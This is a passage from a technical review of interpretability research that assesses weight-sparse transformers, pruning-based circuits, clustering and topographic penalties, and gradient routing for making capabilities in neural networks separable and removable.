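For comparison, Gao and colleagues also pruned a dense model with about the same loss on general code. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of the dense model's at any given task loss.

The paper measures size by the number of edges, which favours sparse models. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only a few. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), removing 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer left circuits with about nine times fewer weights than the dense model's. Yet these circuits didn't take up a smaller share of the remaining weights, and at matched accuracy they were slightly larger by the study's main measure. Some of the 16-fold difference could therefore come from the zeros themselves. The vision result also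 suggests that zeros alone don't simplify a network's computation, and that a model may need to train under the sparsity constraint.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether each circuit was necessary for its task. When they mean-ablated the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact, the task loss rose sharply. Together with the pruning results, this means the circuits are both necessary and sufficient under mean ablation. But causal separability also requires that ablating a circuit have little effect on other tasks, and they measured only the loss on the circuit's own task. With 20 circuits and 20 tasks, they could have ablated each circuit and measured the effect on the other 19 tasks.

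Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, come closer to such a test. They trained models to choose the next step in short logical proofs, where simple tasks need one rule of logic and combined tasks need several. In a model with 75% of its weights at zero, they ablated the nodes that belonged to a combined task's circuit but not to the circuits of the matching simple tasks. Accuracy on the combined tasks fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher.

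The effect is selective, but Sheng and Fu made that likely by choosing only nodes outside the simple tasks' circuits. The drop was also small for at least one combined task. Still, the result shows that some of what a sparse model needs to combine rules is separate from what it needs to apply them.

When fewer weights are zero, a task's circuit may not be necessary for the task. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 small with about 68% of its weights at zero. On two of four tasks, one of them the two-name task from GPT-2 research, removing the circuit barely lowered the score or raised it. This is weak evidence against the necessity of circuits in the OpenAI models, because those models have far fewer nonzero weights and because Yan and colleagues chose nodes by estimating each one's effect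 separately. That method gave much larger circuits than learned masks when Gao and colleagues compared the two.

### The cost of sparsity

Making a model sparser at a fixed size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues got smaller circuits and better predictions by adding channels and neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Training can then select from more possible connections, and each neuron has fewer nonzero connections on average.

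But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Modern chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its units for dense matrices, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the same two limits, so another year of work doesn't seem to have removed them.

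Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They hope instead to build interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to look for the same patterns in larger dense models. This would work only if the patterns are real features of the sparse models rather than products of the search.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

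*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, which Jacob Drori posted on the discussion site LessWrong in February 2026, reports a replication. Drori, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, solving a simpler version of the two-name task, and deciding whether a sentence should end in a full stop or a question mark.

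The main result mostly held up. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the third task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so this advantage can't come simply from having fewer weights between the same nodes.

Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Ordinary text doesn't follow this rule, so training wouldn't have taught it to the model. Pruning still found about 30 nodes that performed the task with a loss below 0.05, which means a probability above 95% for the right word. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes. The difference suggests that the search benefits from what the model has learned, but it also found a small circuit for a function that the model doesn't have.

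The search can do this because there are about $3 \times 10^{78}$ ways to pick 30 nodes out of 5,000, and the nonsense task only requires sorting ten names into two groups. Masks can make even random, untrained networks perform tasks, and Drori's result shows that sparse training doesn't remove the problem. In this report's terms, the nonsense circuit is a pure measurement artefact.

Circuits for real tasks also differed from the full model:

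- In one pronoun circuit, a head attended equally to every token. In the full model, the same head attended strongly to the name. The circuit could do without this because it kept only channels that respond to names and almost nothing else.
- One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full one. Another detected questions only after pruning.

Removing weights can have a similar effect in dense models. Faumi (2026) removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*. All 26 heads of the two-name circuit remained, but the name movers did a different job afterwards. Their contributions changed sign, and the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time.

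Finally, Drori tested whether the circuits generalise. In the simplified two-name task, the pronoun has to match the gender of the first name. During pruning, the two names in each prompt always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by reading the first name, or by reading the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model was right on 89% of prompts with opposite genders and 81% of prompts with the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method, which always fails when the genders match.

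Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs produced circuits that reached the target loss. When the genders matched, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, although the full model succeeds in those cases. Such a circuit would be a bad guide to what to remove, because the full model mainly uses something else.

### Is pruning at fault?

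Layer normalisation, which also complicates measurements of self-repair, may be part of the problem. Suppose ten nodes together add 3 units in the direction of the right answer, in a stream of size 10. After normalisation, their contribution is 0.3. Now suppose pruning keeps only two of the nodes, which add 0.6 units. If the stream also shrinks to size 2, their contribution after normalisation is still 0.3, so the two nodes appear to contribute as much as all ten did.

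When Drori prevented this by fixing the normalisation at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to names of the same gender in the larger model but worse in the smaller one, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. This is reasonable, because a bad pruning algorithm can return a false circuit from a network that also contains a clean one.

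Drori replaced pruned activations with zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori later suspected that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task would then have needed around 100 nodes. The failures therefore don't show that the OpenAI circuits are false. The bracket circuit's correct predictions about long lists are good evidence that at least one of them is partly right.

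In the comments, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition (splitting a network's weights into simpler parts) reported similar problems. If a search can ablate many nodes at once, it can choose nodes that matter but whose effects happen to cancel, and so get almost any result from the few nodes that remain. The researcher suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets instead. Another commenter objected to the comparison with random networks, arguing that although anyone who sorts through enough scrap metal will find something that works as a screw, the shape of a real screw is still good evidence of its purpose. The objection is fair, but the pruning loss alone can't distinguish a real mechanism from one that happens to work.

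Gao and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem in their original paper. They wrote that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that gives the supposedly irrelevant nodes values from other inputs instead of a fixed average. In early experiments, they found this standard much harder to satisfy. They argued that mean ablation was still unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because pushing a network into unusual states should usually hurt its performance. That is plausible for nodes picked without looking at the result. But the pruning algorithm searches for the exceptions, sets of nodes whose removal leaves the score high, so the argument is less reassuring than it seems.

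### What single weights do

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without a pruning search or a chosen task. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short programs as possible descriptions of when the weight matters.

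To test a description $f$, they put the weight back only at the positions where $f$ applies and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}$$

$\text{CE}_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $\text{CE}_f$ is the loss with the weight restored where $f$ applies. Restoring the weight only where $f$ doesn't apply gives a second figure, called the inverse. A description's score is the smaller of its recovery and one minus its inverse.

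Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it only where the description applies leaves an increase of 0.00004, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.00032, the inverse is 0.2, so the score is 0.8. The weight counts as interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all positions. A random description that applied to half the positions would score about 0.5.

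The study covered OpenAI's sparse model, the sparse and dense models from Drori's replication, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. The percentages of sampled nonzero weights that passed were:

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
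| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The abstract says that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description that holds up in testing, but that range doesn't match any column of the results table. The strict test, which requires a reliably high average over ten new samples of text, gives 15.0% and 9.6%. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the descriptions. But the sparse models had higher percentages with all four language models and at every threshold the researchers tried.

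One weight in the OpenAI model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from", which load other code in Python. A neuron in the same model that seems to detect numbers has nine nonzero input weights, which respond to different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits. Some weights are harder to describe without context. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored $-0.98$ when its description could refer only to the current token, but 0.83 when the description could also refer to the previous eight tokens. The true share of interpretable weights could be higher, because the programs can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person".

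Recovery and inverse are close to on-target and off-target effects. The researchers measured them on general text instead of a handful of tasks, and in that respect they are better evidence of selectivity than the original necessity test. But the researchers started with a weight and looked for a matching function, whereas someone who wants to remove a capability starts with the function. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. Removing a single weight has a tiny effect, rarely much more than 0.001 nats. A module for a capability would need many such weights, and the study didn't test removing them together.

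### Bridges to dense models

All of these sparse models are new networks, so the modules in them, if they are real, are trained-in. To find out whether dense models have similar modules in a latent form, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to imitate a dense one layer by layer. Between the two they placed bridges, small learned maps that translate activations. If $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse activations before layer $i$, then $f_i$ translates from dense to sparse and $g_i$ translates back. One part of the training loss penalises the errors in both directions:

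$$L_{\text{bridge}} = \sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\,h_i^s\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\,h_i^d\big)$$

where NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. Other parts require hybrid models to work. A hybrid runs one model up to some layer, translates the activations, and finishes in the other model, and its predictions should match those of the dense model.

A bridge lets researchers turn an edit in the sparse model into an edit in the dense one. If a sparse channel has activation $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on a matched prompt, the change to the dense model is

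$$\Delta h^d = s\,(a' - a)\,r$$

where $r$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues tried this with the channel for the type of quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark and added the change for a single one, and the probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. A similar edit, for a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

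This shows that the dense model has a direction that influences the choice of quotation mark, but not that the model depends on it. The researchers didn't ablate the direction or measure what else changed when they pushed along it. Testing for latent modularity would involve ablating the direction in the dense model and measuring the effect on both string-closing and the model's other abilities.

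Other evidence about dense models is mixed. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on the long lists. They may therefore count brackets by averaging too, though a different method could fail on the same lists. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons of ordinary models are about as good a basis for small circuits as features extracted with separately trained networks. This fits the finding by Han and colleagues that small sets of neurons matter much more to some kinds of task than to others.

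Sheng and Fu compared their dense and sparse models and found little in common. They grouped the connections in each circuit by layer and type of component, then compared the ten highest-scoring groups in each model. The average overlap was 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline. The overlap between attention heads initially appeared to be 0.666, but many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by head number. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. The two models might still use the same method in different layers, but this comparison provides no evidence that the sparse circuit was already present in the dense model.

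Yan and colleagues start from the dense model and approximate each weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$, so that each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from and writes to only a few channels. After they did this throughout GPT-2 small and fine-tuned the remaining weights, the model's loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the sparse model they had trained from scratch on about 140 times as much text. Removing the selected units lowered performance on all four tasks, including the two on which the sparse model's circuits had failed. This method takes much less compute than sparse training and stays closer to the original model. But the fine-tuned version is still an approximation of GPT-2, and the circuit tests measured only the target tasks, so they don't show whether the units can be removed without harming performance on other tasks.

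## Penalties on connections between groups of neurons

Sparse training limits how many connections a neuron has but not which neurons they join, so a sparse network may still link every function to every other. Other methods add a penalty to the training loss that depends on which neurons each connection joins. Connections between distant neurons, or between neurons in different groups, then remain only if they improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

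### Charging connections for their length

In a brain, a long connection costs energy, space and time. An ordinary artificial network has no such cost. Any two neurons in a layer can trade places, along with their weights, without changing the output or the usual penalties on large weights. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, suspected that this is why brains are more modular. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position. The layers lie one above another, and the neurons in each layer are spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 1. In lightly simplified notation, a weight $w_{jk}$ from a neuron at $x_j$ to a neuron at $x_k$ in the next layer has the length

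$$d_{jk} = A\,|x_j - x_k| + y$$

and the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\sum d_{jk}\,|w_{jk}|$$

where the sum runs over all the weights, $A$ sets the price of sideways distance, $y$ is the gap between layers and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $A = 0$, every connection costs the same, and the formula becomes a standard penalty that encourages sparsity without any grouping. In the first experiments, $A$ was 2 and $y$ was 0.1. A connection straight up therefore cost 0.1 per unit of weight, while one that crossed half the layer cost 1.1.

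Gradual training can leave a useful neuron far from the neurons it works with, because moving it would mean weakening good connections before building new ones. So every 200 steps, the algorithm takes the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with the neuron in its layer that shortens the connections most, if any swap helps. The weights move with the neurons, so swaps don't change the function the network computes.

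The clearest results came from networks trained to compute formulas. One had to compute $y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$ from the same four inputs. After training, its connections formed two parallel strands, one for each output. If no connections join the strands, removing one can't affect the other, so here the wiring would be enough to show that they are causally separable. However, the evidence is a diagram that draws smaller weights as thinner lines, and Liu and colleagues note that the thinnest are invisible to the naked eye. Some connections between the strands could therefore remain unseen, and Béna and Goodman's networks showed that even a few remaining connections can carry a lot of information.

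Liu and colleagues describe the loss in performance as modest or nil. That is fair for accuracy on handwritten digits, which fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. But the error on two of the three formula tasks, although very small to begin with, grew about 8-fold and 11-fold.

### Three strands for one task

The method also produced modules in a multilayer perceptron, rather than a transformer, trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The network split into three strands, and removing one cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the strand.

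Liu and colleagues compare the strands to voters in a majority vote, but if three voters usually agreed, removing any one of them usually wouldn't change the result. The strands may instead each add to the score of every possible answer, so that the right answer reliably scores highest only when all three contribute. On either account, they all serve the same function. The experiment shows that each strand is necessary, but it can't show selectivity, because the network had no second function that the ablation could have left intact. The layout was also sensitive to chance, since adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights changed the connections between the second layer and the output.

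The one transformer in the study had two layers, each with a single attention head. It received one example of a number multiplied by an unknown factor, and had to multiply a new number by the same factor. Few neurons stayed active after training. The researchers compared these neurons' activations with the factor and found that pairs of neurons jointly represented it in a nonlinear form. The task again had only one function, so this is evidence of a small circuit rather than of separate modules.

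### The share of weight inside groups

Instead of positions, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used fixed groups, which they call clusters. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix $W$ into $k$ clusters and define clusterability as the share of squared weight that stays inside a cluster:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad L = L_{\text{pred}} - \lambda C$$

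The minus sign means that training raises $C$ while it lowers the prediction loss. Take a layer with four inputs and four outputs, where the first two of each form one cluster and the last two form another:

$$W = \left(\begin{array}{cc|cc} 3 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\ \hline 0 & 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 2 \end{array}\right)$$

The squares in the top-left block are 9, 1, 4 and 4, which add up to 18. Those in the bottom-right block are 4, 9, 1 and 4, which also add up to 18. The other two blocks contain four ones between them, so

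$$C = \frac{18 + 18}{18 + 18 + 4} = 0.9$$

Random weights would score about $1/k$, or 0.5 here.

The researchers first tried clustering neurons that had strong connections or similar gradients. The initial advantage of this disappeared during training, so they instead divided each layer into equal blocks of consecutive neurons, usually four blocks per layer. Neurons are therefore assigned to clusters arbitrarily, and any particular function a cluster has must come from training.

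They trained small image classifiers and a one-layer transformer for modular addition. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia on Wikipedia text, and a Gemma model with about a billion parameters on chemistry questions. In GPT-2 and Pythia, they applied the penalty to the matrices that lead into and out of the MLPs. It was easy to satisfy, and with four clusters, Pythia-70m's score rose from 0.24, roughly that of random weights, to 0.97 in two passes through the data. The addition transformer reached almost complete separation in every component and still solved its task, apparently with the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer.

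### Why a high score proves little

These scores are no evidence of functional modules, because the training loss contains $C$. The optimiser could raise $C$ even on data with no functions to separate. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports an example from ordinary pruning. On random data, removing small weights raised a related clusterability score, but only to the score of a random network with the same distribution of weights.

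A follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), compared networks with copies whose weights had been shuffled, which is a sensible way to correct for sparsity. The comparison doesn't help with a network trained on the score itself, because shuffling destroys the arrangement that the penalty produced, whether or not that arrangement has anything to do with function. Even without such a penalty, a network's weights can become more modular when its computation doesn't, as *Sparse but Not Simpler* found after pruning a vision transformer.

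The score also makes the clusters look more isolated than they are, because squaring the weights reduces the share contributed by small ones. In the worked example, 10% of the squared weight is between clusters, but if the inputs are independent and vary equally, the typical signal between clusters is $\sqrt{4/36}$, or a third, of the signal within them. For Pythia-70m's score of 0.966, the same calculation gives 19%, which could easily be enough to transmit a few bits.

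The penalty also treats each matrix separately, and Golechha and colleagues point out that a module several layers deep needs matching clusters from one matrix to the next. In a transformer, the clusters of an MLP also write to the residual stream, where attention heads without any penalty can mix their outputs. Clusters that are well separated inside the MLPs can therefore still interact elsewhere in the network.

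### Switching clusters off

Any claim about a cluster's function must be based on ablations. Golechha and colleagues zeroed a single cluster to test whether it was necessary, and zeroed all the others to test whether it was sufficient.

In the classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for classifying trucks. Another was mainly responsible for ships, but also helped with aeroplanes and birds. The researchers suggest this is because all three have pointed front ends.

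A network trained without the penalty specialised just as much when cut into four arbitrary blocks, so the truck cluster alone doesn't show that the method worked. The paper's first version, from February 2025, was titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*. By July, the paper had a new title and an abstract stating that clustered models "do not exhibit more task specialization".

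The control matters because there are 40 ways to pair four clusters with ten classes, and nobody predicted which pairs would stand out. A few neurons that respond to trucks could end up in the same cluster by chance. It is also much easier to explain a cluster's effects in terms of pointed fronts after seeing which classes it affects than to predict those classes beforehand.

The chemistry questions came with subject categories, which made this test closer to one where the functions are named in advance. Hardly any cluster in Gemma specialised in a category, with or without the penalty, and the penalised model performed worse.

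The GPT-2 results are inconclusive. The main text describes a chart as showing that only one or two clusters can handle most test items in the penalised model. The appendix describes the same chart as showing that, for many items, three of the four clusters can each do so alone. According to a separate figure, about 80% of items can't be handled by any single cluster. All of these tests also used zero ablation, which is particularly unreliable in GPT-2.

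Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for modules at the wrong level of detail. A simpler explanation is that the penalty doesn't depend on what each cluster does, so a network can satisfy it perfectly with four clusters that each do a quarter of everything. Splitting by function suited Liu and colleagues' formula network because its two outputs used different inputs and sharing would not have helped, but ordinary text doesn't divide so cleanly.

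A network trained on several known tasks would be a fairer test of these penalties. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trains a two-block transformer on five arithmetic tasks together, but its penalty encourages sparsity in general rather than grouping.

### Smaller circuits

The penalty seemed to shrink circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, the researchers repeatedly removed connections that made no difference and counted the parameters that remained. The ordinary network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than the clustered network's.

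Golechha and colleagues argue that this can't simply be the effect of having fewer nonzero weights, because only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters run between clusters. But 1,024 is probably the number of weights inside clusters, because a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, split into four clusters, has 1,024 weights inside them and 3,072 between them. Those 3,072 weights are still only 1.1% of the network, but they should be compared with the size of a circuit. If an ordinary circuit contained 3% of the network's parameters, including all 3,072 of these, deleting them would shrink it by more than a third.

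Even a real reduction in circuit size wouldn't show that the functions had separated. The circuits for trucks and ships could both shrink and still share most of their weights, so that removing one would damage the other. Showing separation would require measuring how much the circuits overlap, but the published comparison covers only their size.

The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that clusters simplify a layer. A layer of $n$ neurons can hold a number of nearly perpendicular directions that grows exponentially with $n$, and splitting it into clusters replaces one large exponential with a sum of much smaller ones. Fewer possible directions should mean fewer features to search through. But this reasoning works only if each feature lies within one cluster. A block-shaped weight matrix doesn't guarantee this, because the next layer can still read a pattern spread over all the clusters.

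### Making neighbours alike

Topographic penalties are based on another property of the brain, that nearby neurons tend to do similar things. Each unit in the model has a position on a two-dimensional sheet, and the loss encourages neighbouring units to resemble each other. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) introduced a penalty of this kind, TopoLoss, and applied it to vision models and small language models, including GPT-Neo-125M. *Topoformer* (2025) instead used spatial constraints in a model like Google's BERT. Both papers report maps of related units with little loss of performance.

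Arranging units into a map doesn't by itself make them modules. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) compares two versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data with and without a spatial loss. Units selective for particular kinds of image, sound or thought appeared in both versions, but they were clustered with the loss and scattered without it. The difference was smallest for the higher cognitive functions. Clustering doesn't make the selective units easier to remove cleanly, because software can ablate any list of neurons, however scattered.

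The most direct causal test so far used a vision transformer. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained it with a version of TopoLoss that penalises differences between the weights of adjacent units:

$$L_{\text{topo}} = \alpha\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{adjacent}} \lVert w_i - w_j\rVert^2$$

For each of 20 image classes, they found the 16 units that the class activated most. They copied those units' activations from an image of that class into an image of another class, and compared the change in the output with the change from copying 16 random units. The results, averaged over three training runs, were:

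| Penalty $\alpha$ | Effect relative to random units | Average distance between the 16 units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 61.4% |
| 1.0 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 59.6% |

The selected units gained influence as the penalty grew. Ranka and colleagues call these units "topographic clusters", but chose them by activation, not position. Even under the strongest penalty, they were only 6% closer together than in the ordinary model, where they were about as far apart as randomly chosen units. The penalty also did not make individual units more selective for a class. The selected units may have gained influence because units with similar weights tend to push the output in the same direction, so their contributions add up instead of partly cancelling.

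The result may also depend on the model. In a smaller vision transformer, the ratio never rose above 1.42, although that model had only one training run at each strength. In the larger one, comparing the three runs' averages gave $p = 0.082$. The paper's main p-value, $p < 0.0001$, comes from treating the 60 combinations of class and run as separate observations, but the 20 classes in one network aren't independent.

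As with Han and colleagues' neurons, copying in activations shows that these 16 units can push the model towards a class, but not that they are necessary for predicting it. Ranka and colleagues also didn't measure how these units affect predictions of other classes, so a unit that helps identify every kind of dog could count towards both the poodle and beagle clusters.

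## Gradient routing: deciding which data may update which parameters

Unlike a penalty on connections, gradient routing uses labels on the training data to influence what each part of a network learns. Before training, the experimenter reserves part of the network, such as 64 neurons in each layer, and arranges for text about one subject to update mainly that part.

### Masks on the backward pass

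Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network makes a prediction, and a backward pass, in which backpropagation works back from the loss to find every weight's gradient. The gradient is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes, and the optimiser uses it to update the weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the forward pass alone and multiplied some of the gradients on the way back by a mask, which can differ from one example to the next. If $v$ is a value inside the network and the values $u$ depend directly on it, the masked gradient for example $i$ is

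$$\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u}\alpha^{i}_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

With every mask $\alpha$ at 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A mask of 0 blocks the path from $u$ back to $v$.

The algorithm takes only a few lines of code. After computing a layer's activations $a$, the program passes on

$$x = m \odot a + (1 - m)\odot \text{stop}(a)$$

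where $m$ is the mask and $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same values as $a$ but counts as a constant in the backward pass. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the prediction doesn't change, but gradients flow back only through the first term.

Suppose a network has two neurons, with A reserved for one subject and B for everything else. Each multiplies the input $x$ by an input weight and then by an output weight, and the network adds the results. If $x$ and all four weights are 1, the output is 2. On an example from the reserved subject, the output should be 3. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(y-3)^2$, every weight has a gradient of $-1$, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises each one to 1.1. Masking B's activation protects B's input weight but not its output weight, which comes after the mask. A later variant masks the gradients of the weights themselves and protects both. The results after one update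 are:

| Training | B's input weight | B's output weight | Output | Output without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.42 | 1.21 |
| B's activation gradient masked | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.31 | 1.10 |
| B's weight gradients masked | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.21 | 1.00 |

B alone produced 1.00 before the update. With the activation mask, B therefore still learns about half as much as it would in ordinary training.

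### Digits, California and stories about trees

Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Images of digits 0–4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and images of digits 5–9 only the last 16. To check the split, they trained extra decoders, called certificates, to redraw all ten digits from only one half of the numbers. The certificate that used the last 16 had an average error of 0.08 per pixel on digits 5–9 and 0.32 on digits 0–4, for which it drew almost the same image every time.

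Routing achieved this only with the help of penalties during training, mainly a heavy one on the size of the code. In a version without the penalties and with a separate main decoder for each group of digits, the certificate's errors became 0.08 and 0.09. An encoder trained only on digits 5–9, also without penalties, kept enough information to redraw digits it had never seen. Choosing which data trains a part therefore doesn't determine what the part can represent, and subjects that need the same features will be hard to separate by routing alone.

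The next test used a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next word was "California", the researchers blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 to every dimension of the residual stream except one. After training, "California" was the word most closely aligned with that dimension, followed by words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", for which no gradients had been blocked. Pushing the residual stream along the dimension made the model write about California in four of five published samples. Like forcing tokens onto chosen experts, this shows that the dimension can influence the output, but not that it is necessary for writing about California.

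To test removal, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set, whose content the model should be able to lose, was the 20% of stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands. The retain set was the rest. They called the procedure Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the first five layers.
2. Train the model from scratch, with masks on words typical of the forget set. The added neurons learn from these words as usual. The original neurons learn less from them or, for a word like "tree", learn in the wrong direction, because the mask is negative.
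3. Delete the added neurons, then fine-tune briefly on 64 retain stories to repair the damage.

The main comparison was with data filtering, which trains a new model without the forget stories. When every forget story had a label, data filtering was the hardest method to undo by fine-tuning on 64 forget stories. When some labels were missing, the routed model forgot more than the filtered one, before and after this fine-tuning. Deleting the extra neurons had almost no effect on a control model trained without masks, so the routing caused the forgetting. But the routed model also performed worse on retain stories, and its performance fell further as more data was routed.

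Given an opening about a big oak tree, the filtered model wrote fluently about a character called Bob who buys some thread, but the story didn't seem to reflect what an oak tree is. The routed model's text was ungrammatical ("The down the an ice cream truck and snow started to fall"). Even in a story that began without trees, it put a lost toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy", leaving out a word that was probably "tree".

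Because the masks were negative, the original neurons might just have learned to avoid certain words. A preliminary check counts against this explanation. Compared with a model that never saw the forget stories, the routed model did better on the masked words in those stories and worse on the other words.

The result was much less clean in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words such as "virus" and "DNA" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating those neurons wasn't selective, since it raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. The researchers then trained the model for 32 steps on general text to repair it, and for 20 steps on two virology documents to see whether the knowledge came back. The loss ended up 0.18 nats above its original value on virology but only 0.03 above it on general text. The effect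 was therefore selective only in the repaired model, and the reserved neurons were not causally separable when the researchers removed them.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found a likely reason. They used similar masks to confine a model's memorisation of repeated stories to reserved neurons. The masked model learned more slowly than an ordinary one, and deleting the reserved neurons worsened its predictions on new text, increasingly so as training went on. Because the masks affect only the backward pass, the rest of the network always trains with the reserved neurons active and comes to depend on them. Their solution was to switch off a story's reserved neurons whenever the model trains on anything else.

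### Absorption

Data filtering fails on any document that the labels miss. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing is more forgiving, because routing a few labelled examples into a region also draws in related knowledge from examples without labels. They call this absorption and propose that it happens in three steps:

1. The labelled examples create features in the reserved region that are useful for the wider subject.
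2. The model also uses these features on unlabelled examples, so its errors there are smaller.
3. Smaller errors produce smaller gradients, so the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

The last step follows from the usual loss function. If the model gives the right token a probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is $p - 1$. Suppose the reserved neurons raise $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 on an unlabelled sentence about viruses. The gradient then shrinks in size from 0.9 to 0.1, so the rest of the network has about a ninth as much to learn from the sentence.

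The results above fit this account. "Oregon" and "Texas" ended up on the California dimension even though neither word was routed there. This is weak evidence, because ordinary models also tend to represent similar words in similar ways. In the 0.7-billion-parameter model, the final loss on virology was still 0.17 nats higher even when the researchers excluded the 20 routed words from the calculation.

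A comparison with an older design, DEMix, tests the second step more directly. DEMix has one expert for the forget set and another for the retain set, and only one of them runs on each token. When some forget stories had no label, deleting the forget expert did not remove their content. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the forget expert being off while the model processes an unlabelled story, so the expert's features can't reduce the error.

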